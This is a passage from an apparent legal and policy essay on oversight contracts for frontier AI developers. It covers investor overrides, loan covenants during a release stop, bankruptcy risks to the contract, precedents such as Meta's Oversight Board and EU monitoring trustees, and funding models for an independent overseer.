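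Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, argues that letting a supermajority of investors override the trust makes the arrangement workable. There is a good practical case for that view, because investors put billions of dollars into a frontier developer, and few would do so if a handful of trustees could ruin it with no remedy. Without that money, the developer would soon have no frontier models to oversee. Requiring a supermajority also leaves the trust fairly safe in an ordinary quarrel, since neither management alone nor a bare majority of investors can dismiss the trustees. OpenAI's history offers some support, since it suggests that an overseer's legal power may not survive its first use if investors and staff refuse to accept it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but reinstated him within five days after most of the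 staff threatened to leave and investors objected.

The opposing view is that investors have the strongest reason to end the trust when it matters most, which is when safety would cost them a great deal. They might never need to vote, because trustees who expect to lose their powers over an unpopular choice may choose directors more agreeable to investors, and outsiders would see only sensible appointments.

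Which side is right depends heavily on who holds the votes. Suppose ending the trust takes 80 percent of all votes. If founders and employees who support it hold 25 percent, outside investors can't end it without some of them. If new share sales reduce that holding to 15 percent, outside investors could end the trust on their own, even though its wording and the trustees' conduct haven't changed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the following week. A listing could make a supermajority harder to assemble, because many small holders don't vote, but it could also make one easier if founders and staff sell to a few large funds. The count also depends on which classes of share may vote.

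Fried's position seems stronger for a power to stop releases than for a power to elect directors. A vote of all stockholders takes weeks to arrange, so a 14-day stop would usually end before the vote. An oversight contract could therefore let a supermajority end the arrangement, as long as the vote can't lift a stop already in force and takes effect only after several months. This would protect investors against a persistently unreasonable overseer without giving them a quick way to get a particular model released. It would probably satisfy most investors, and the public would lose little.

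### Judging a mostly confidential record

These two cases are good evidence that such powers can exist. OpenAI has continued to release models and raise money while a committee could halt any release, and Anthropic has grown very quickly while a trust chose part of its board. A developer that says investors would never tolerate outside authority has to explain why they tolerated these arrangements. It could reply that investors accepted them because both bodies are less independent than a true outsider.

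The record is much weaker evidence that either body improves safety. OpenAI hasn't published how many reviews its committee has done, which makes the committee's delays hard to interpret. Two formal delays in ten reviews would suggest an active committee, while two in a hundred might suggest a passive one. Even the full count would not show how many dangerous models the committee let through. The trust is even harder to assess, because the public couldn't tell whether trustees had privately persuaded Anthropic's directors to postpone a model or had never tried.

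Confidentiality also limits what critics can find. In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It could confirm compliance with five, three of which concerned the location of the headquarters, the text of the mission and the publication of a charter. It had to presume compliance with eight others because it had no sign of a breach and no way to look for one. It listed three as potentially breached, including the mission-only rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. A bad outcome is weak evidence about what directors considered, since directors who cared only about the mission could still have misjudged a test. The attorneys general know more than the campaigners, but nothing from their regular meetings with OpenAI is public.

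Much of the secrecy is unnecessary. The critics asked for a written record of each committee decision, made at the time, and for publication of the documents that define the committee's powers. Neither would expose a model's design or help an attacker. OpenAI could also publish how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how many days, and what kind of risk was involved. That would be a first step toward the standard Christiano described when he joined the committee, when he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

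## Protecting the arrangement from creditors, investors and insolvency

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust has kept a product off the market for months. A stop that long would strain an oversight contract, because the developer would still have to pay its bills without the revenue meant to cover them. Complying with the overseer could then put the developer in breach of its loan agreements.

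### Bills that continue through a stop

The largest bills are for computing power. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, according to a Reuters report on its confidential prospectus (*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, 29 September 2026). It would owe about 80 percent of that even if it left the capacity unused. Its contract with Google alone comes to $111.1 billion, and Anthropic must pay Google for any shortfall in its promised spending.

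Published totals for Anthropic's future spending vary. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating a separate $807 billion estimate as a fixed debt, because it combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

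During a stop, the monthly payments matter more than the total. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, expected in December 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic could cancel most of an earlier version of this deal on 90 days' notice. That would help little in a three-month stop, because notice given at the start would expire just as the stop ended.

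These contracts were signed on the assumption that revenue will keep growing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's annualized revenue was about $46 billion. Much of the difference would presumably have to come from models it hasn't released yet. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the capital invested in such companies "bets on speed."

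A short stop wouldn't endanger Anthropic. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A fortnight's delay costing $420 million would use about 0.3 percent of that. Smaller developers have much less money to cover a delay, and even Anthropic might struggle if a stop kept its new models off the market for a year.

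At OpenAI, much of the risk has fallen on other companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt* relays a Financial Times analysis from November 2025, which found that OpenAI had little debt of its own and hadn't drawn on a $4 billion credit line. But SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or build its data centres, and other firms relied on contracts with OpenAI to service about $28 billion in loans. A long halt at OpenAI could therefore cause a company that never signed the oversight contract to default.

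### A covenant that fails in month two

Anthropic was also about to expand its credit line to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, citing Bloomberg. The covenants of such loans are rarely public before a listing, so an example of how one could fail has to be invented.

Suppose a smaller developer has $4 billion in cash and has promised its lenders that it will keep at least $3 billion. In normal months it spends $0.1 billion more than it earns. The overseer then stops its main model, which cuts revenue by $0.5 billion a month and raises the monthly outflow to $0.6 billion.

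| End of month | Cash with no stop | Cash during a stop | Total standby funding needed to keep $3.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.9 billion | $3.4 billion | None |
| 2 | $3.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 3 | $3.7 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

The developer could have gone ten months before reaching the minimum, but with the stop it breaks the covenant after about 50 days, even though it has paid every bill and still has nearly $3 billion in the bank. If it owes $5 billion and the lenders demand immediate repayment, it can't pay. Other lenders and suppliers may then have the right to end their contracts, because many agreements treat a default on one debt as a default on all.

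Management would see this coming from the first week and tell the board that the company had to release the model or face bankruptcy. The directors might well override the stop for that reason alone. The overseer would also feel the pressure, since few people want to bankrupt a company over six escapes in 400 test runs. If the contract ignores the developer's loans, long stops will therefore be the hardest for the overseer to enforce.

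### Clauses for lenders, and why they may refuse

The developer should negotiate with its lenders before it signs the oversight contract, while it still has cash and alternatives. It needs five things.

1. **Consent.** The lenders agree in writing that the developer may sign the contract and obey a stop. Otherwise they could later argue that the contract itself broke a promise not to restrict the business.
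2. **A covenant holiday.** The minimum falls to, say, $2.0 billion during a stop and for 60 days afterwards. In the invented case, cash is $2.2 billion when a three-month stop ends. Even if revenue returns at once, the normal outflow reduces it to about $2.0 billion over the next 60 days, so the developer has to raise about $1 billion before the old minimum applies again.
3. **No default caused by a stop.** Lenders may not treat the stop, the overseer's public notice or the lost revenue as a "material adverse change", a common ground for refusing to lend or demanding repayment. A missed payment still counts as a default.
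4. **Standby credit.** A bank or investor commits $0.8 billion that the developer can draw only during a stop. The developer must be able to draw it even if its prospects have worsened, since they will have. The other loan agreements must also permit the extra debt.
5. **A direct agreement between the lenders and the overseer.** The lenders promise to warn the overseer before they demand repayment, and not to make a release the price of their patience. The overseer promises to tell them when a stop begins and ends, without giving them its confidential findings.

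The developer may need both the holiday and the credit. If customers take a month to return after a three-month stop, cash falls to $1.6 billion by the end of that month, below even the lower minimum. With the $0.8 billion loan, the developer would still have $2.4 billion. At an invented fee of 1 percent, keeping that credit available would cost $8 million a year. The overseer should never provide the credit, because it would then have money at stake in its own decision.

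Lenders have good reasons to refuse a covenant holiday. A minimum-cash covenant is meant to make the borrower negotiate early. In the invented case, it lets the lenders start negotiating when the developer has $2.8 billion left, and a holiday could delay that until about $2.0 billion remains. The lenders would also accept a risk controlled by an overseer that loses nothing if they aren't repaid. They might suspect a struggling developer of welcoming a stop to escape its covenants. A fair compromise would limit the holiday to three months in any year and start it only after the independent panel has extended the emergency hold.

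Developers with weak credit may not get even that. Lenders reportedly offered much better terms for data centres when Oracle signed the lease instead of OpenAI (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers, so it took control*). By April 2026 OpenAI had also reportedly missed internal revenue targets (Chivers 2026, *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*). A lender that already doubts a borrower's forecasts will charge heavily for the risk that the overseer orders a stop, or refuse to take on that risk.

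The developer's best answer is that lenders already bear this risk without limits. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 away from every customer for 18 days, with no agreed end date. With a contract, lenders at least know how long a stop can last and who can end it. A stop might also prevent an accident that would destroy the borrower, though a lender with a short loan may reasonably expect to be repaid before any such accident.

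Suppliers and investors need separate terms. The developer could ask its cloud companies to let it postpone or resell computing capacity during a stop. This will be awkward if the supplier also makes competing models. Anthropic's prospectus says Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, customers and competitors, and that their incentives may not fully align with its own.

A new investor could offer the developer rescue money in the second month of a stop, on condition that it drops the overseer. The oversight contract should therefore forbid the parties to weaken or end it during a stop, even with the overseer's consent. Existing investors may have their own way to change the arrangement, as they do with Anthropic's trust. In any prospectus, the developer should also describe the overseer's power to order a stop and what a stop could cost, so that shareholders can't later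 claim they weren't warned.

### The chief restructuring officer as a model

Companies in financial trouble already give outsiders power by contract. A chief restructuring officer, usually from a turnaround firm, manages the company's cash and negotiates with its creditors. No statute creates the job. The officer's authority comes from an engagement letter and, in bankruptcy, court approval, as Rosen (2026) explains in *How Boards Should Exercise Oversight of the Chief Restructuring Officer*.

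A good engagement letter specifies which daily decisions the officer takes over from management and reserves asset sales, new loans and legal settlements for the board. It also states that the officer works for the whole company, not for the lender who suggested the appointment. Rosen regards "full authority" without clear limits as a warning sign, along with late disclosure of conflicts of interest and pay that rewards only speed.

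Many of these limits come from the J. Alix Protocol, which grew out of a settlement in about 2001 between the turnaround firm Jay Alix & Associates and the US Trustee, the Justice Department's watchdog for bankruptcy cases. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas' *In re McDermott International, Inc* (2020) reprints it. Its main rules are:

- The firm may do only one job in a case. It can't supply officers and also act as financial adviser or buy the company.
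- An independent board approves the officers, directs them and can remove them by majority vote.
- The firm discloses its links with lenders, directors and possible buyers, and any part it played in the decision to hire it.
- It reports its staffing every month and its pay at least every quarter. The court reviews any success fee at the end.
- The company may indemnify the officers on the same terms as its other officers, but may not indemnify the firm.
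- An investment fund linked to the firm may not invest in the company for three years afterwards.

Section 327(a) of the Bankruptcy Code requires professional advisers to be "disinterested", which rules out anyone who was an officer of the company in the previous two years. Many restructuring officers would fail that test because they start work before the bankruptcy. Companies began hiring turnaround firms under section 363(b), which covers unusual uses of the company's property and has no such test. The Protocol copies section 327's safeguards into these appointments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2019).

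Judges disagree about whether this works. In *McDermott*, Judge David Jones called the Protocol "completely unnecessary" and complained that firms followed it selectively and used it to keep their invoices from the public. McDermott's first application did not make clear whether the court would review a $5 million success fee. Rosen presents the ruling as a rejection of sweeping authority, but the opinion is mostly about disclosure and fees. Jones approved the appointment under section 327(a) and credited the turnaround team with much of the case's success.

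A restructuring officer can get very wide powers if everyone who holds those powers agrees. *In re K.G. IM, LLC* (2020) concerned the owner of the Il Mulino restaurants, whose lender claimed a right to take over management after a default. The two managers settled by giving an outside firm "sole and exclusive power" over the companies. The US Trustee objected that the officer would answer to no board. Judge Martin Glenn of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York upheld the arrangement because both managers had consented and Delaware law lets the managers of a limited liability company delegate all their authority.

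An AI developer organised as a corporation can't rely on that, since section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law keeps management under the board. Theus (2008), in *Who is Responsible Here?*, doubts that more than a few state statutes, if any, let a corporation irrevocably hand over its affairs. Theus was a lawyer for the US Trustee's office and was arguing its side, but Glenn's ruling doesn't contradict this point about corporations.

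Courts are even more reluctant when creditors want to impose an outsider. In 2006 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to let a group of noteholders put independent decision-makers in charge of some companies in the Adelphia cable group. Rosen cites that case as emphasising that restructuring officers work under the board and owe duties as other officers do. Judge Robert Gerber's opinion is more tentative. In a footnote, he assumed, without deciding, that restructuring officers have some such duties, and said he wouldn't expect them to have a board's powers.

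In the Adelphia case, appointing a trustee would have counted as a default under both the group's bankruptcy loan and the $17.6 billion sale of its business. A developer should check whether its loans and sale agreements treat outside control as a default, because a lender could try to apply such a clause to an overseer.

An oversight contract can copy the Protocol's single-role rule, disclosures and regular reports, but not the board's right to dismiss the outsider at will, which suits an officer who serves the company but would ruin an overseer's independence. A restructuring officer could also come into conflict with the overseer. If the overseer halted a release for a long time, lenders might insist on appointing a restructuring officer, whose quickest way to raise cash would be to release the model. The officer's engagement letter should exclude any power to do so.

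### What bankruptcy can do to the contract

If the developer files for bankruptcy under chapter 11, its management normally stays in charge while creditors wait to collect. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the company reject a contract under which both sides still have substantial duties. An oversight contract is one of these, because the overseer still has to review models and the developer still has to give access. Judges usually allow a rejection that makes business sense, and dropping an overseer who is blocking the main source of revenue could easily meet that test.

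Rejection of the contract counts as a breach, so the overseer can claim damages. But it would usually share what is left with other unsecured creditors, who often receive only a small fraction of what they are owed. Its financial loss may also be little more than its unpaid fees, since a dangerous release would mainly harm other people.

The Supreme Court limited the effect of rejection in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019). Tempnology, a sportswear company, had licensed its trademarks to Mission and then rejected the agreement in bankruptcy. The court held that rejection doesn't cancel rights a company has already granted, so Mission could keep using the trademarks. Justice Elena Kagan compared this to a dealer who leases out a photocopier and promises to service it. If the dealer rejects the lease in bankruptcy, it can stop servicing the copier but can't take it back.

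Much of an oversight contract resembles the servicing in *Tempnology*'s photocopier example, so the developer could probably stop giving the overseer new logs and interviews. The overseer has a better claim to keep what it already has, such as test results and the right to publish them. The authority to stop a release is harder to classify. The overseer could argue that the developer had already given up the right to release the model, while the developer would call the stop a promise about its future conduct, which it can break and pay damages for. *Tempnology* doesn't settle which is right.

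A drafter can strengthen the overseer's position by limiting the developer's rights to the model itself. For example, a separate company could own the weights and license them to the developer on condition that it releases nothing during a stop. Kagan also wrote that a bankrupt company's estate gets no greater rights than the company had before, so the developer would still have only a limited licence. This arrangement would complicate the developer's taxes and deprive its lenders of valuable collateral. A court might also treat the two companies as one if they never operated separately in practice.

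The automatic stay causes a more immediate problem, because once a company files for bankruptcy, section 362 forbids outsiders to take control of its property without the court's permission. An overseer that called a new emergency hold might break this rule, and asking a judge first could use up much of the 72 hours. Government agencies have an exception for enforcing safety laws, but a private overseer doesn't. The contract should therefore let the overseer give its findings to a public authority at once. A bankrupt developer must still obey state law in running its business, so a statutory duty would still bind it even if a contractual one did not.

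The developer may also sell the weights. Under section 363(f), a court can approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property, and the buyer wouldn't be a party to the oversight contract. That section doesn't require the judge to consider whether the buyer can handle a dangerous model. Congress has restricted sales of personal data, but model weights have no equivalent protection. If a company promised customers not to pass on their details, it generally can't sell those details in breach of that promise until the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and examined the sale.

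The direct agreement with lenders is useful here because the developer isn't a party to it and so can't reject it. Lenders with a claim on the weights have great influence over who buys them, and could promise the overseer to support only a buyer who signs the same oversight contract. They would want something in return, since the promise would reduce the number of bidders and probably the price.

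A veto in the developer's certificate of incorporation should also last longer than one in a contract. Glenn noted in *K.G. IM* that shareholders generally keep their governance rights during a chapter 11 case. But a court can appoint a trustee to replace the board, and a reorganisation plan can cancel the old shares and rewrite the certificate. The overseer could then lose its golden share unless the plan provides for a new one.

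### Vetoes over a bankruptcy filing

Since bankruptcy can do so much damage to the contract, a drafter may want the overseer's share or a friendly director to be able to block a filing. Courts have treated such vetoes inconsistently:

- In *Intervention Energy* (2016), a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce a veto held by a lender, which had obtained a single ownership unit for that purpose.
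- In *Lake Michigan Beach Pottawattamie Resort* (2016), an Illinois judge rejected a lender's veto because the agreement freed the lender from any duty to consider the company's interests.
- In *Franchise Services of North America* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld a veto held by a shareholder with a large genuine investment, even though its parent company was also a creditor.
- In *Pace Industries* (2020), another Delaware judge let a company file despite a veto that its certificate gave to preferred shareholders.

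*K.G. IM* cites the Pace decision and a general policy against letting creditors veto a bankruptcy filing. An overseer with one share and no money invested would look more like the lender in *Intervention Energy* than the shareholder in *Franchise Services*. A director's veto would be more likely to be enforced, but only if the director owed the usual duties to the company, and those duties might require the director to approve a filing.

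The overseer doesn't need a veto over an insolvency filing. Ten days' confidential notice of a planned filing would give it time to finish urgent reviews, preserve its evidence and ask the court to keep the contract in force. If the contract does include a veto, it should be in a separate clause, so that a judge can strike it out without affecting the overseer's power to stop a release.

### When an overseer becomes liable for control

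An overseer that supervises more than the developer's release and safety decisions may become liable for the developer's debts. In the classic case, *Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), Cargill had financed a small grain company in Minnesota and gradually came to supervise much of its business, making repeated recommendations and holding a right to approve major decisions. When the grain company collapsed, the state's supreme court held Cargill liable to 86 farmers the company hadn't paid.

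Holding vetoes over a company rarely gives the holder a director's duties to it, but the way the holder uses them can. In *Basho Technologies* (2018), Delaware's Court of Chancery found that an investor had used its contractual vetoes to cut a company off from other funding and force it to accept the investor's own terms. The court held that the investor had controlled the company for that transaction, and had therefore owed it a director's duties and breached them.

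An overseer that only sets a safety condition for a release therefore takes fairly little risk. The risk is much greater if it also tells the developer which supplier to pay, which executive to dismiss or which rescue loan to accept. Someone who decides which bills a struggling company pays can become personally liable for payroll taxes that the company withheld from wages but never handed over to the government.

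Control also matters after a bankruptcy filing, because the Bankruptcy Code treats a person in control of the company as an insider. The estate can generally recover certain payments made to ordinary creditors in the 90 days before bankruptcy, and to insiders in the year before. An overseer treated as an insider could therefore have to return months of late-paid fees.

The hardest case is a long halt to the developer's only product. Even if the overseer confined itself to safety, creditors will say that it decided whether the company survived. It can protect itself by recording the safety trigger for every decision and by staying out of meetings about cash. It should also have insurance that the developer has paid for in advance, because a bankrupt developer's promise of indemnity is just another unsecured claim.

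## Appointing, paying and removing the overseer

An overseer can lose its independence while the developer is still solvent. If the developer picks the overseer, sets its budget and decides every year whether to renew its contract, the overseer has a reason to be lenient, even if the contract's triggers are carefully drafted. Two existing arrangements try to prevent this, although the supervised company pays for the oversight in both. Meta set up a trust to separate its Oversight Board from the company, and the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, wrote a standard contract for trustees who monitor companies after a merger.

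### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to rule on whether particular Facebook and Instagram posts should stay up. Meta put money into a Delaware trust, which owns a company that runs the Board and contracts with its members, so the members aren't Meta employees. The trust serves a stated purpose rather than a beneficiary. Delaware law upholds that purpose without a time limit, much as it would for a charity, according to Business Law Today (2019).

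Under the trust agreement reproduced in the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta can't take back the money it has put into the trust, and the trustees must keep that money in a US government money market fund unless Meta allows something else. Meta has no general duty to add more. The bank that administers the trust may recommend further funding, but Meta may ignore the recommendation.

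The Oversight Board says Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would provide more money to keep the Board running through 2028. Carozza gave no amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites a Reuters figure of $13 million, less than a tenth of what Meta promised in 2022. The trust that funds the Board may still have had earlier money, so the Board's budget may not have shrunk by that much. Even so, the Board's members know that Meta will decide whether to fund it in 2029.

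Meta also appoints the trustees, normally three to eleven people, and chooses their chair. Around the end of each trustee's term (two years at first, then three), it can direct the trustee to resign without giving a cause. At other times it can remove a trustee if someone has filed a formal police complaint accusing them of gross negligence or serious misconduct, even if the accusation is false. The trustees formally appoint and remove the Board's members, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Meta therefore can't itself dismiss a member who rules against it, but it appoints the trustees who can. None of these accounts describes Meta using its power over the trustees to punish a member.

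The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, while its policy recommendations only require a public reply. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part, but "in part" could cover anything from near-complete adoption to a token change. The trust agreement is also weaker than "binding" suggests, because Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the decisions. An oversight contract should state that the developer will obey an order to stop.

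Meta can also keep some subjects from the Board. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, and the Board called the withdrawal "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022).

This record shows that a large company will obey an outside body for years when doing so costs little. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas the 14-day stop in the invented example cost the developer $420 million.

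### The European Commission's monitoring trustees

The European Commission sometimes allows a merger only if the companies sell part of their business. Until the sale, a monitoring trustee checks that the seller keeps that part viable and separate. If the seller misses its deadline, a divestiture trustee can sell that part without a minimum price, using a power of attorney that the seller signed in advance.

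The appointment procedure prevents deadlock. Under the European Commission's (2003) model commitments, the company proposes one or more candidates for monitoring trustee within a week of the merger decision. If the Commission rejects them all, the company has another week to propose at least two more. If the Commission rejects those too, it names a trustee, whom the company must appoint.

The standard contract is the European Commission's *Trustee Mandate* (2003). The company and the trustee sign it, but the trustee acts on behalf of the Commission, which can give it orders that the company can't. The trustee gets full access to the records, staff and premises that the job requires, and reports to the Commission within 15 days of the end of each month. The company receives a non-confidential version of each report.

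The company and the trustee negotiate the fee, which must not impede the trustee's independence, and the Commission has to approve it. The trustee may also hire advisers at the company's expense. If the company rejects an adviser, the Commission can hear its objections and approve the adviser anyway.

A company can dismiss a trustee only for good cause, such as a conflict of interest, and only with the Commission's prior approval. The Commission can also order a replacement after hearing the trustee. The outgoing trustee may have to stay until a successor has received all the relevant information, and the job ends only when the Commission releases the trustee. The parties also need the Commission's approval to amend the contract.

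The Commission has since revised these texts, which are guidance and don't bind companies. Its current explanatory note appears in *Tabel de concordanță* (2026), a comparison table by Moldova's competition authority, Consiliul Concurenței. The note describes a two-party contract that creates a three-party relationship, and the ban on instructions from the company remains.

There is little evidence on how well the trustees perform. A study for the Commission found that companies had not fully implemented a third of the dozen EU antitrust remedies it examined, according to MLex's *Study of EU antitrust remedies highlights shortcomings, calls for bolder approach* (2025). The study recommended using monitoring trustees more regularly. But these were not merger cases, so the study is stronger evidence of the need for monitoring than of the quality of the trustees.

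### Who chooses the overseer, and who can remove it

A private oversight contract has no Commission to supervise it, so the parties need an appointing body of outsiders to approve the overseer, its budget and any removal. Arbitration institutions often appoint neutral people when two sides can't agree, but they know little about AI. CAISI has the relevant expertise, but it belongs to the department that cut off customers' access to Fable 5 in June.

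For a first contract, a committee of three would probably be enough to choose the overseer. The developer names one member, a research body that takes no money from developers names another, and an arbitration institution names the chair. The panel that extends emergency holds shouldn't choose the overseer, because it would then be judging the decisions of people it had picked.

The developer can nominate first, as in the European model, with three candidates and then two more if the committee rejects them all. The committee makes the final choice. Letting the developer nominate is a reasonable concession, since it has to trust the overseer with its most sensitive secrets.

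Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. They also report that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms. The trustees choose their own successors, which makes the short terms less dangerous. A one-year term would be much worse for an overseer whom the developer could decline to renew, because the overseer would make every important decision within months of the next renewal. A non-renewable four-year term avoids this problem. The first deputy could serve two years, so that the two posts never fall vacant together.

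The contract should list the grounds for removal:

- misconduct that a neutral person has found proved
- a conflict of interest that the overseer concealed
- a serious leak
- repeated failure to meet deadlines
- incapacity

The grounds for removal shouldn't include an unpopular decision or a single wrong one. But the developer needs some protection against an overseer who is persistently unreasonable. If the appeal judge lifts three of the overseer's stops within two years for lack of evidence, the committee should have to consider a replacement.

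An accusation alone should never be enough to remove an overseer, because a developer could arrange for somebody to make one. The committee could suspend the overseer while it investigates. The deputy would then take over all the overseer's powers, and any current stop would remain in force. If both posts are empty, the committee should have five days to find a temporary overseer, and the developer should not release a covered model until one is in place. Meta's trust agreement allows 90 days before others can fill a required vacancy, and a developer could release several models in that time.

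### Three ways to pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An oversight contract can pay the overseer in three main ways.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Can start at once, with one signature | The developer can threaten to stop paying |
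| Several developers, through a pool | No single developer can cut off the money | All the payers may prefer a lenient overseer |
| An insurer | The payer loses money if the overseer misses a danger | Nobody knows how to price the worst risks |

A developer can pay the overseer directly without gaining much control over it, if it pays early. Suppose the overseer costs $20 million a year. On signing, the developer puts $40 million into a trust, and each January it must bring the balance back up to $40 million. If it stops paying, the overseer can continue for up to two years. Meta's trust has no such duty to refill. In the invented example, a single day's delay costs $30 million, which is more than the overseer costs in a year, so a developer that objects to the contract as too expensive probably has another reason.

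Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to fund their proposed supervisor from a pool. In a pool, the size of each developer's share matters as much as the total. If developers pay in proportion to their spending on computing power, one might provide 60 percent of the budget and have nearly as much influence as a sole payer. The contract could cap each share at 30 percent, but the pool would then need at least four developers to cover its costs. Rivals who meet to discuss the overseer's budget may also discuss other matters, which raises the competition-law problem again. An independent administrator should collect the money and prevent the developers from getting involved in each other's business.

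### The case for an insurer

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and republished by the Institute for Law and AI, criticises a group of American laws and bills. They would have the state license private organisations to verify that AI developers meet safety goals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain such a verifier. Connecticut has already passed a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Supporters say that private specialists understand AI better than any agency could, and that competition keeps their standards high.

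The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Verifiers would then have a financial reason to be lenient, and competition could make this worse, because developers could switch to a more lenient one. The state might limit the damage by revoking the licences of verifiers that do poor work, but officials would first have to notice it.

The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which the insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk. The Institute for Law and AI explains elsewhere why this can make insurers behave like regulators. An insurer can charge lower premiums and win customers when risks are lower. After selling a policy, it also saves money whenever it prevents an accident, which is why car insurers pay for safety training and track how their customers drive.

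A contract can't make insurance compulsory, but a developer could buy a policy and let the insurer appoint and pay the overseer. Unlike the other two designs, this would give whoever pays the overseer a reason to want dangerous models stopped.

Car insurers can estimate risk from millions of accidents, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Full cover for the $20 billion harm in the earlier example should cost about $20 million a year, before expenses and profit, if the harm's annual probability is 0.1 percent, and $400 million if it is 2 percent. Insurers couldn't tell from experience which figure is right, because even 30 years without a catastrophe would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an annual probability as high as 9.5 percent. They also couldn't learn much about the models of the thirtieth year from those of the first.

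The insurer would also bear only part of the loss from a very large accident, so its incentive to prevent accidents is weakest for the ones people worry about most. If the policy pays at most $2 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the harm comes to $2 billion or $200 billion. One flaw in a widely used model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer or leave no one alive to file a claim.

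An insurer could be too strict about smaller accidents, because it saves money when a stop prevents a claim but pays nothing towards the delay. The developer could then switch insurers at renewal, which would push the insurer back towards leniency. An insurer might also want the overseer to publish as little as possible, since lawyers for accident victims would read every report.

Insurers seem wary of covering AI risks. New standard forms for excluding these risks took effect in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Google has arranged AI cover through Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such deals are still rare.

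For now, insurers would be better suited to requiring an overseer than to choosing one. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI who now runs the auditing institute AVERI, told Fortune (2026) that insurers or investors could push AI companies to hire independent auditors. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer that has no overseer. The first contracts should probably combine this requirement with advance payment into a trust, and move to a pool once enough developers have signed.

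### Budgets, staff and conflicts of interest

The appointing body should set the overseer's budget each year, up to an inflation-adjusted ceiling in the contract. A separate reserve, perhaps $5 million, would pay for extra testing during a hold. If the developer disputes an invoice, the appointing body should rule within ten days, and the overseer should keep working in the meantime.

Nobody on the overseer's staff should earn a bonus that depends on what the overseer decides. The European Commission favours tying a divestiture trustee's fee partly to a timely sale, which makes sense because the Commission always wants the sale to happen. An AI overseer should stop some releases and allow others, so a bonus for either decision would distort its judgement.

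The European mandate names the trustee's key staff and requires both the Commission and the company to approve any change. An oversight contract shouldn't give the developer this veto, because the developer could use it to keep out a capable critic. The developer could instead have five days to object on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and the appointing body would rule on the objection.

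Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The disclosure has to cover more than fees. Fortune reported that AVERI's own funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage says those employees want more scrutiny of their employers, and that may well be true, but readers can judge such ties only because AVERI disclosed them. An overseer should also disclose shares, research grants and the jobs of close relatives.

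Later employment needs limits too. In the European Commission's *Contrat de mandat* (2013), members of the trustee's team need permission to work for the company until a year after the mandate ends, or up to three years in special cases. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period both for people moving from an auditor to a developer and for those moving from a developer to an auditor. A two-year wait seems right for the person who can order a stop. The overseer should pay them part of their salary during that time, since few good candidates would take the job if it meant two years without suitable work afterwards.

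Confidentiality clauses should protect the developer's secrets without keeping the overseer from reporting what it finds. The European mandate can't restrict what a trustee tells the Commission. An AI overseer should likewise be free to tell the developer's board, the hold panel and the appeal judge anything relevant. An overseer that works for several developers needs a separate team for each, and those teams shouldn't exchange secrets.

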